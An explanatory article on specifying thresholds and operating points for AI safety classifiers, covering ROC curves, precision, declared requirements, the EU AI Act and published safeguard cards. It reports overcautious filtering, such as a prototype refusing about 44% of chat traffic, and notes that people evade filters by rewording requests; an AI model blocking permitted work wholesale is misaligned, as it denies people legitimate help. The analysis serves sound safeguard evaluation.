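# Specifying thresholds and operating points for enforcing safety constraints on AI systems

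## What an operating point is and why a safety rule needs one

An operating point is a pair of numbers describing an automated detector at its current setting, namely the share of rule-breaking cases it flags and the share of harmless cases it flags. Radar crews in the Second World War used this kind of analysis to tell targets from clutter, and radiologists later used it for reading chest X-rays, according to *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024). AI companies now put detectors, called classifiers, between their models and the public to enforce rules about what the models may help with. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on one of the company's models as smaller AI systems that block the model's response when a request looks harmful.

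### From a rule to a threshold

Some requests clearly break the rule "block requests for help with making weapons", and a great many clearly do not. Others are harder to classify, such as a chemistry student asking why a certain compound is unstable, or a novelist who wants a bomb scene to sound right. The rule does not specify how likely a request must be to break it before the software should block it. Two engineers using the same detector could therefore both follow the rule, even if one blocked requests at the first hint of danger and the other waited for near certainty.

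Software can enforce some rules exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user. Software can enforce a daily cap on transfers by adding up the amounts, and it can stop all activity once the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal information to people outside an approved list is harder to enforce, because a person or a program has to judge whether a text contains personal information, and either will sometimes be wrong. Rules about weapons, fraud or cyberattacks depend on similar judgements.

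For these rules, the software gives each case a score, which is higher the more likely the case is to break the rule. If the score is at or above a threshold, the software acts, for example by blocking the request or sending it to a human reviewer.

The scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, so no threshold can prevent both missed harmful cases and false alarms. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki illustrate this with a medical test on which patients average 80 and healthy people average 60. A threshold of 70 misses every patient who scores below it. Lowering the threshold to 65 catches more patients but also wrongly flags more healthy people. If we assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the test flags 84% of patients and 16% of healthy people at a threshold of 70, and 93% of patients and 31% of healthy people at 65.

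Different fields have different names for the resulting rates.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of rule-breaking cases that the system flags | true-positive rate, recall, sensitivity |
| Miss rate | share of rule-breaking cases that it does not flag (one minus the detection rate) | false-negative rate |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that it flags | false-alarm rate, one minus specificity |
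| Precision | share of flagged cases that break the rule | positive predictive value |
| Prevalence | share of all cases that break the rule | base rate |

An operating point is a detector's detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, on a stated population of cases. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, define it the same way. The population belongs in the definition because the same threshold can give different rates on different cases. *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) reports a detector that finds 71.6% of crossing pedestrians at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 83.5% at 10%. Those are two operating points of one detector, and both are averages over weather conditions. In bad weather, the detector finds fewer pedestrians at the same false-positive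 rate.

A safety classifier has a threshold even if nobody chooses one. Developers commonly leave it at 0.5, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages. A classifier's scores need not behave like probabilities, so a score of 0.5 may not mean that a request is more likely than not to be harmful. The benchmark tested three classifiers at varying thresholds, and two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, achieved their best F1 at around 0.1. F1 is a measure that combines precision and detection rate. At 0.5, both classifiers would have let through harmful requests that they could have caught at the lower threshold.

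### One rule, two settings

An example shows the size of the gap. An AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 seek help with a weapon and 999,900 are harmless, so the prevalence of weapon requests is 0.01%. The service can run its detector at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests that pass | 5 | 20 |
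| Harmless requests that it blocks | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 14% |

At setting A, the detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999, so only 95 of its 10,094 blocks are correct, a precision of 0.9%. At setting B, it catches 80 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones, so 80 of about 580 blocks are correct, a precision of 14%.

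A company could truthfully say that it enforces the rule at either setting. But A stops 15 more harmful requests than B and also about 9,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 630 for each additional harmful one. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the 15 requests could lead to and what the people who sent the 9,500 were trying to do. Many people would accept it if the requests concerned a pandemic pathogen, but hardly anyone would for a rule against swearing.

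Overall accuracy, the share of requests the system handles correctly, is not a useful measure here. It is 99.0% for A and 99.95% for B, but a system that blocked nothing would reach 99.99%.

Precision is low at both settings because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. The relation is:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ [detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

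If 1% of requests were harmful, rather than 0.01%, setting A would have a precision of 49% with the same detector and threshold. Precision depends on the traffic as well as the system, which is a reason to state an operating point as a detection rate and a false-positive rate. A change in prevalence alone does not affect these two rates, but they do change when the kinds of cases change, as with the pedestrians in bad weather.

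The same arithmetic explains why researchers look at very low false-positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for text that hijacks a model's instructions, reports detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real traffic is harmless and a safeguard that blocks too much of it becomes unusable. Setting A in the example above has the strictest of these rates, 1%, and still blocks 10,000 users.

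### The ROC curve and the area under it

Sweeping the threshold across the whole range of scores gives every operating point a detector offers. When the threshold is above the highest score, the detector flags nothing, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise, reaching 100% when the detector flags everything. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that guesses at random produces the diagonal, while a good one produces a curve that bends towards the top left corner, where the detection rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero.

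Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki interpret the AUC in two equivalent ways, as the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one and as the average detection rate over all possible false-positive rates. The AUC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks cases.

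The AUC does not show which threshold is in use. Settings A and B can be two thresholds on the same detector, and therefore two points on the same ROC curve. A company that published only the AUC would then publish the same figure for both. Shire and Kim point out that adding the same amount to every score preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, but can push harmless prompts over the threshold.

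The AUC is not a safe basis for choosing between detectors either. It averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, so half its weight comes from rates above 50%, where few safety systems could run, and only a hundredth from rates below 1%, where A and B lie. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on evaluation, notes that two classifiers with equal AUC may differ at the threshold that matters. In the medical test, patients average 80 and healthy people 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, which gives an AUC of 0.92. A second test would have the same AUC if healthy people scored as before but patients averaged 91.6 with a standard deviation of 20. If the doctor can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 83 on both tests, and the first finds 37% of patients while the second finds 66%. At a false-positive rate of 40%, the first test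 is better, finding 96% of patients compared with 93% for the second.

Real detectors with respectable AUCs can have unacceptable operating points. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour. At the study's assumed rate of ten frames a second, that is a false alarm on nearly three-quarters of the 36,000 frames in an hour. Ray had 23 language models judge the same 132 instructions, 35 of which were attacks. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUC of 0.81, but keeping its miss rate within 10% under Ray's procedure required a threshold at which it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. That figure is partly due to the small sample, which forced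 a cautious threshold, but nobody could have worked it out from the AUC.

A reviewer also can't tell from the AUC alone how far to trust a flag. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools that predict violent offences, estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, a "high-risk" label is right about 70% of the time if half the population goes on to offend, about 25% if a tenth does, and about 10% if 3% does.

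Ray concludes that developers of safeguards for AI agents should state a target operating point, such as a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% of harmless actions blocked. An AUC cannot be converted into such a requirement, because many different curves have the same area under them.

A stated pair of rates is reliable only if the errors were counted correctly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined published results for detectors that compare texts by similarity. The public code had estimated errors at the threshold of 0.5 by drawing a straight line between neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve, instead of counting them. For one simple detector, this gave a false-positive rate of 50%. Counting directly, the study found that 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%, scored at or above 0.5. A buyer who relied on the published figure would have rejected this detector,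 even though it caught 99.7% of the positive cases.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI safety use the word "threshold" for three things that need separate names.

The threshold itself is the cut-off on a detector's score, such as 0.5 or 0.1. It is meaningful only for one version of one detector, because another may distribute its scores quite differently.

An error limit is the highest error rate that a requirement allows, for example "a false-positive rate of no more than 1%". It can stay the same when the detector changes, and people who have never seen the software can debate it. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a product that screens traffic to language models, sets the error limit separately from the detector's thresholds. It first fixes the limit at 1%, which it calls a deployment choice. Operators report that above roughly this rate, users tire of the alerts and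 start to ignore or bypass the detector. A search then finds the thresholds that give the best F1 within the limit, and the developers publish the result so that others can audit the operating point. The notation can be confusing, because *Gate AI* uses the Greek letter tau for the error limit, while *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* uses it for the score threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. It applies to an AI model as a whole, before any single request arrives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that these levels differ substantially between companies and outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has reached one.

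All three can apply to one product. A company judges that a model's hacking skill has passed a capability threshold, so it decides to put a classifier in front of the model. Someone then has to set error limits, which are how many attacks the classifier may miss and how many harmless requests it may block. An engineer looks for a score threshold that meets those limits. If the company announces only that the model passed the capability threshold, the public doesn't learn the error limits or the score threshold.

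### The case for declaring the setting

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much a company can disclose about its safeguards without specifying the operating point. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted, but it doesn't give the miss rate. Three weeks later, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately widened a "safety margin", blocking many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It had also added a classifier that stopped one reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in the other direction, which in testing reduced how often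 biology questions sent users to a less capable model by about 85%. These posts show which way the company moved each time, but the 99% is a detection rate for a single technique, and the June account of the wider margin gives no overall detection rate or false-positive rate for the rule.

Suppose that a request for weapons help gets through a system of this kind and a newspaper prints the answer. At setting B the provider, which built the system, expects 20 such requests in every million to pass, so the incident alone cannot show whether the system is failing. If the provider had declared a miss rate of at most 20% beforehand, an auditor could measure the actual rate. A rate of 40% would mean that the system was failing, while 20% would mean that it was working as set and that any complaint should be directed at whoever chose the setting. Without a declared value, the provider can choose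 either explanation afterwards. The same problem affects a user whose harmless request is blocked and a person whom police stop after a face-recognition match. A declared operating point lets an auditor tell the two explanations apart. It is a record, made before use and available to auditors, of the threshold, its error limits and the conditions under which they hold. The record need not be public, so the provider can withhold details that attackers could exploit.

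The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that an audit without such a record can support either side. The news organisation ProPublica found that false-positive rates were higher for Black defendants and called the tool discriminatory. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implies the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) tested both claims with an auditing program and could validate either one, depending on which definition of fairness they gave it.

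## Turning a written safety rule into a declared requirement

Nobody can test a system against the rule "block requests for help with making weapons" until someone specifies what the rule leaves open. A declaration does this in nine entries: the event that counts as a violation, the unit the provider counts, the population of cases, the labelling standard, the error limits, whether those limits hold on average or for every group and category, the action that follows a flag, who may change the threshold, and the version and date.

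### The event and the unit

A rule against "help with making weapons" could apply to requests or to answers. If it applies to requests, asking for a nerve-agent recipe breaks the rule even if the model refuses, whereas if it applies to answers, the violation occurs only when the model supplies something useful. With the same detector, a provider whose model refuses most such requests will count far fewer missed violations if the rule applies to answers.

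OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety report on an image generator, counts violations by the finished image. It gives detection rates for the check on the user's prompt, the check on the image, and the two combined. Suppose the image check catches 80% of violating images and the prompt check catches another 10%, for a combined rate of 90%. If the provider published only the combined rate, a customer who used the image check alone would expect it to miss 10% of violating images, but it would miss 20%.

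A detector may also respond to a substitute for the event. Some developers train detectors of child sexual abuse material on real abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most cases. Others avoid these images by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, the combined detectors miss abuse in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. If a developer tests such a detector only on nude images of young-looking people, the measured detection rate will not reflect those misses.

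The choice of unit can change an error rate several-fold. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful messages and every rewording has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries ten wordings then has a 40% chance of at least one success. Likewise, if the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a conversation of 30 harmless messages has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block. For video, the hour is often a more useful unit, because even a 1% false-positive rate per frame means 360 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

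Problems also arise when a system flags one thing and the resulting action targets another. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into abuse material. Automated detection had flagged posts from hijacked social media accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong. These flags would be correct if counted by image, but counting by suspect would give about 2,300 false positives, each of which a prosecutor had to read before dropping it.

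### The population and the labels

Setting A from the million-request example has a precision of 0.9% on real traffic, but it would reach 99% on a test set in which half of the requests are harmful. A provider that doesn't state which population the precision was measured on can quote 99% to customers who will get 0.9%.

*Qwen3 CSAM Guard 0.6b v1*, the documentation of a small classifier for text prompts, provides more detail than most. It lists a suggested threshold for each variant of the classifier, with the resulting detection rate and precision on 4,633 test prompts in 16 languages. But language models appear to have written those prompts, so a service that adopts a suggested threshold still has to find out how the classifier performs on what its own users type.

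Someone must also decide which test cases broke the rule. In OpenAI's image report, an automated grader decides by consensus over ten judgements. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors but doesn't help with violations that the grader consistently fails to recognise. Suppose that 100 images break the policy and the detector catches 80. If the grader recognises those 80 and only 5 of the other 20, the reported detection rate is 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of 80%. The remaining 15 images are counted as harmless, so they don't appear as misses. A labelling standard therefore states who labels the cases, which written definition they apply and how they resolve disagreements.

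### The limits and the groups they cover

A declared requirement needs limits on both misses and false positives, because a system could meet a limit on misses alone by blocking everything, or a limit on false positives alone by blocking nothing.

A filter's overall error rate can be much lower than its error rate for one kind of request. Suppose that ten of the 100 harmful requests in the million-request example concern pathogens. A filter could miss all ten, along with ten of the other 90, and still have an overall miss rate of 20%. False positives can also be concentrated in this way. If 1% of harmless requests are chemistry homework, a filter that blocked 5% of the homework questions and no other harmless requests would have an overall false-positive rate of 0.05%.

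Limits for each group prevent this, but they require enough test cases from every group, and the provider may have to lower the threshold for everyone to protect the group that the detector handles worst. The provider also has to name the groups beforehand, because with enough ways of dividing the users, a critic can always find some group that does badly and the provider can always find a division that looks fair.

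### The action, the authority and the date

The tolerable number of false positives depends on what a flag triggers. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A wrong flag may thus suspend one person's access for a day and expose another to a police inquiry. If a declaration omits the action a flag triggers, the provider can attach a harsher penalty to the same threshold and truthfully report an unchanged error rate.

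Responsibility for a threshold can easily become unclear when two companies are involved. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free service that returns both yes-or-no flags and scores for each category of harm. A deployer that acts on the flags accepts OpenAI's threshold, while one that acts on the scores has to choose its own. Unless the two companies record who sets the threshold, each can blame the other after a failure. The same can happen within one company, where an engineer dealing with complaints about false alarms may raise the threshold without telling the people responsible for missed harmful content.

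The version and date tie the figures to a particular system. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least twice in the summer of 2026, so a rate measured at the June launch did not apply to the September product. The date also shows that the provider set its limits before it saw the test results.

### Working down from a safety objective

A provider can derive its error limits from the harm it will tolerate from the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are about to taxi into a prohibited area. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network checks each image for a no-entry sign, and further software determines from a series of images whether a sign is there.

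The safety assessment classes a failed alert as minor because pilots watch for the signs themselves and the system only backs them up. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how their failures combine, and allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. It then halves this figure, mainly because it assumes that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. The detector may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

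The next step is to calculate the time available for detection. An aircraft taxiing at 15.4 metres per second needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Detection has to begin at 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or just over a second, before the pilot must start to react. Pai adopts an earlier study's figure of 12 images for this window.

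The software counts the images in which the network found the sign and confirms the sign if the count reaches a confirmation threshold, k. The count plays the part of the score. Let m be the share of images in which the network misses the sign. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that the system misses the sign altogether is:

P(sign missed) = the sum, for i from 13 − k to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

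Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With k = 6, the system misses a sign if it fails to detect it in seven or more images, and the formula gives the allowed miss rate of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai leaves a margin by limiting m to 10%, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. k and m have to be set together, since by the same formula m could be as high as 17% if five detections were enough, but only 8% if the software required seven. The earlier study chose five detections and a per-image miss rate of 19%, which by Pai's formula would miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice the allowance.

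Pai adds a tolerable miss ratio for each run of 12 images. At m = 10%, a run has 1.2 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Adding these and dividing by 12 gives a ratio of 18.7%. Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error closely enough would require at least 26,393 independent images.

A declaration should specify whether the miss ratio applies to every run or to the average across runs. If it applies to every run, a network that meets the 10% limit will regularly violate the ratio. Three misses in 12 images are already 25%, and a network that misses exactly 10% of images at random will have three or more misses in 11% of runs. Applying the ratio to the average adds nothing, because it is looser than the 10% limit.

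The weakest assumption is that the images are independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, a network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect every other sign in every image. It would meet the 10% limit per image but fail on 1,000 signs in 10,000, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but uses the assumption only to set the requirements and insists that testers check them on realistic sequences. That is adequate if the testers measure missed signs as well as missed images.

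The derivation also leaves limits on false alarms for later work. A network that reported a sign in every image would satisfy all of Pai's limits on misses. Suppose instead that the network wrongly reported a sign in 10% of images of an empty taxiway, again independently. Lowering the confirmation threshold from six to five would then make false alerts eight times as frequent, and the requirements would allow it.

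The provider of a weapons filter could work downwards in the same way, starting from the number of dangerous answers it is willing to let through in a year. This would be harder than for an aircraft manufacturer, because no regulator has published a table that converts the severity of such an answer into an allowed frequency, and because people who want the answer will search for wordings the filter misses.

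### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9(8) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them, before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must set the thresholds themselves, because the Act does not specify values or define "probabilistic threshold". The phrase makes most sense as an error limit, because a test can compare measured performance with an error limit but not with a cut-off on a score.

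Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The European Commission has explained that "accuracy" here means a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, which is broader than the share of correct outputs.

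These duties cover AI in listed areas such as education and law enforcement, and in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot's weapons filter would normally fall outside them. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the duties to the listed areas from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

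Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that no technical procedure can determine what level of accuracy is appropriate. They identify four choices in any evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each involves a judgement about which errors matter and who should bear the risk. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. A developer who reports the share of correct diagnoses treats missing a cancer as no worse than flagging a healthy mole. Setting the acceptance threshold requires a similar judgement about how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for fewer needless referrals.

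Even Pai's calculated limits rest on a judgement that a minor failure is tolerable once in 1,000 flight hours. Aviation authorities made that judgement openly and for every manufacturer, whereas the AI Act leaves each provider to make its own. A provider could set a maximum miss rate of 40%, test against it and pass. A regulator could object that 40% is not appropriate, but would have no official figure to cite.

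European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness that could fill this gap, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt it will. They expect it to prescribe procedures and documentation, because standards committees usually avoid disputes about values and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates for such different uses. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmark development, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether any was under way. If they are right about the standard, the written justification for a limit will matter as much as the limit, because a regulator will have little else to assess.

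### OpenAI's classifier card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published much of what a declaration needs in a model card for a classifier that looks for CSAM in images. A model card describes how developers built and tested a model. OpenAI gives vetted organisations free access to the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the document the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free software for reviewing flagged content and connected that software to the classifier at launch, so it has an interest in the project's success.

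*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the tests, the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as high. An average could easily have hidden this gap. If one in ten test images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall detection rate would be 84%, and it would pass a requirement of 80%.

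Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom belongs to ROOST, want OpenAI to investigate the gap and demonstrate improvement, but they also credit it for publishing the figure. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap will carry over to real cases only if the test images resemble them, and that American racial categories are a poor guide to what a person looks like in a picture. ROOST notes that, according to the card, performance is also weaker on images of the youngest children.

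The figures on precision are harder to use. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so precision would nearly double. But it could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%, and a team deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know which. The detection rate is also unknown, because both tools could be missing the same large share of abuse.

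Three companies that tested the classifier early each reported a different quantity, and none reported a full operating point. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. The video company invideo AI found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on its banning policy as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a detection rate for one category.

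The largest gap relative to the nine entries is that these figures are measurements, not limits. A detection rate of 61.3% describes how the classifier performed. A limit would state the lowest rate OpenAI accepts for any group and what it will do if the classifier falls below that rate, so that anyone could judge whether a later improvement was sufficient. ROOST points out that the tests also leave out video.

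OpenAI could not complete some of the entries on its own, so each deployer has to declare its own threshold, population and error limits. ROOST expects organisations to use the card to set their thresholds and plan their review capacity. A social network that filters uploads and an investigator who sorts reported material have very different proportions of abuse in their images, and the classifier's errors have different consequences for them. OpenAI does decide part of the action, because it approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

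### A specimen declaration

The sample requirement below is for the service in the million-request example, whose provider has chosen setting B. The threshold, the roles and the limits for particular groups are invented.

Setting A would break this declaration because its false-positive rate is too high, even though it catches more harmful requests. The declared unit also lets critics point out a weakness before anything goes wrong. At a miss rate of 20%, a person who words the same request in five ways has a 67% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. A provider that found this unacceptable would add a per-user limit.

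| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Event | A request that seeks practical help with making a weapon capable of killing, whether or not the model would have refused it. Fiction, history and safety questions count only if they ask for usable instructions. |
| Unit | One request, read together with the conversation before it. |
| Population | All text requests to the public service in its ten supported languages. Expected prevalence: 0.01%. Images and business accounts have separate declarations. |
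| Labelling standard | Two trained reviewers apply the definition above without seeing the detector's score. A third decides where they disagree. |
| Error limits | Miss rate of at most 20%. False-positive rate of at most 0.05%. |
| Groups and categories | The limits above hold on average. In addition, the miss rate is at most 10% for biological weapons and at most 30% for every other weapon category and every language. The filter blocks at most 1% of harmless chemistry and biology questions. |
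| Action | The service withholds the answer and offers an appeal. A single flag never leads to a suspended account or a report to the police. |
| Threshold and authority | Threshold: 0.92. The head of safety may change it with the written agreement of a reviewer outside the product team, who records the change before it takes effect. In an emergency the head of safety may lower it alone and must record this within 24 hours. |
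| Version and date | Detector version 3.1, rule version 4. Declared on 1 December 2026. Valid until 28 February 2027 or until the detector, the rule or the underlying model changes, whichever comes first. |

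## Choosing the threshold

After defining what counts as a violation and which errors it will tolerate, a provider still has to choose the score at which the detector acts. Engineers can minimise the expected loss from errors, cap the false-positive rate, cap the miss rate, or match the number of flags to what the available reviewers can handle. These rules can give very different thresholds for the same detector.

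To compare them on the million-request example, suppose that harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful requests have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Setting A is then a threshold of 2.33, and setting B is a threshold of 3.29. (The 0.92 in the specimen declaration is setting B on a scale from 0 to 1.) Real scores rarely follow curves this regular, so the thresholds below are illustrations.

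### Minimising expected cost

This rule requires the score to be a calibrated probability, so that 20% of requests with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c_FP the loss from blocking a harmless request, and c_FN the loss from letting a harmful one through.

Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of p × c_FN.

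Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. The service should then block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

In the example, only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so the probability that a request is harmful reaches 0.1% at a score of 2.63, which is about ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. With the threshold set there, the detector catches 91.8% of harmful requests and blocks about 4,300 harmless ones. If a wrongful block counts as one unit of loss, the errors add up to about 12,500 units, compared with 15,000 at setting A and 20,500 at setting B.

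The rule works well when someone can justify an estimate of the harm from each error, as a bank can for card fraud, but it is much harder to apply to weapons. If a miss were 100,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the threshold would fall to 1.35 and the service would block about 89,000 harmless requests. There is little evidence for choosing between a ratio of 1,000 and one of 100,000 when the request concerns a pathogen.

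The rule also fails if the probabilities are wrong for live traffic. Suppose the developer calibrated the scores on a test set in which half of the requests were harmful. A service that used those scores and blocked every request above 0.1% would block 54% of its harmless traffic.

Leaving prevalence out of the cost formula has the same effect. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes a filter for text that reaches language models in road-traffic systems. The paper's formula multiplies the false-positive rate and the miss rate by their respective costs, then adds the results. This suits its test data, half of which are attacks. On the million-request example, with costs of 1,000 to one, the formula would also lead to blocking 54% of harmless requests, but the paper's 3% cap on the false-positive rate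 would prevent this.

The chosen threshold is 0.42, with reported rates of 2.7% for false positives and 2.0% for misses. These figures need checking before anyone relies on them, because the reported miss rate is higher, at 2.4%, at the lower threshold of 0.30, and lowering a threshold cannot increase misses on the same cases.

### Capping false positives

Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the engineer sets a maximum false-positive rate and then seeks the highest detection rate within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best detector for any such maximum flags the cases whose likelihood ratio is above a cut-off. This ratio is how many times as common a case is among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If a detector's score rises with the ratio, the engineer only has to lower the score threshold until the false-positive rate reaches the maximum.

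The engineer runs the detector on a calibration set of harmless requests and sorts the scores. With 10,000 requests and a cap of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Ten cases are few enough that chance can affect the result. In the million-request example, the same cap gives a threshold of 3.09, and the detector blocks about 1,000 harmless requests and catches 84% of the harmful ones.

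The method doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a missed weapons request would cause or how common such requests are. It also needs no harmful examples to set the threshold, which helps when real ones are rare or illegal to possess. It suits a service that knows how many interruptions its users will tolerate. *Gate AI*, for example, adopted a 1% limit.

But the cap does not limit misses, so a provider that uses this rule has to measure the detection rate separately and decide whether it is high enough for launch.

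### Capping misses

A provider can instead fix the miss rate and accept whatever false-positive rate results. For a miss rate of at most 1%, the threshold in the example falls to 1.51, and the detector flags about 66,000 harmless requests. Compared with setting A, this threshold catches four more harmful requests and flags about 56,000 more harmless ones, or about 14,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

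Such a cap makes sense when a miss would be catastrophic and a false positive does little harm, for example because a flag only triggers another check. If a flag blocks the user, false positives can make the product unusable. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put robustness first when they chose the design and thresholds of a prototype to protect an Anthropic model from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though they did not state a miss limit. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype without finding a method that got full answers to all ten test questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

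The cap's reliability also depends on the harmful examples used for calibration. An engineer sets the threshold so that the detector catches 99% of known cases, but people who want a forbidden answer look for wordings unlike those cases. Conversely, a few very unusual examples in the calibration set can lower the threshold and greatly increase false positives.

### Matching flags to reviewers

When a flag sends a case to a person, staff time limits how many flags are useful. Suppose the service receives its million requests in a day and employs five reviewers who can each read 50 cases a day. A threshold of 3.57 produces 250 flags, of which about 73 are harmful. The other 27 harmful requests go unread.

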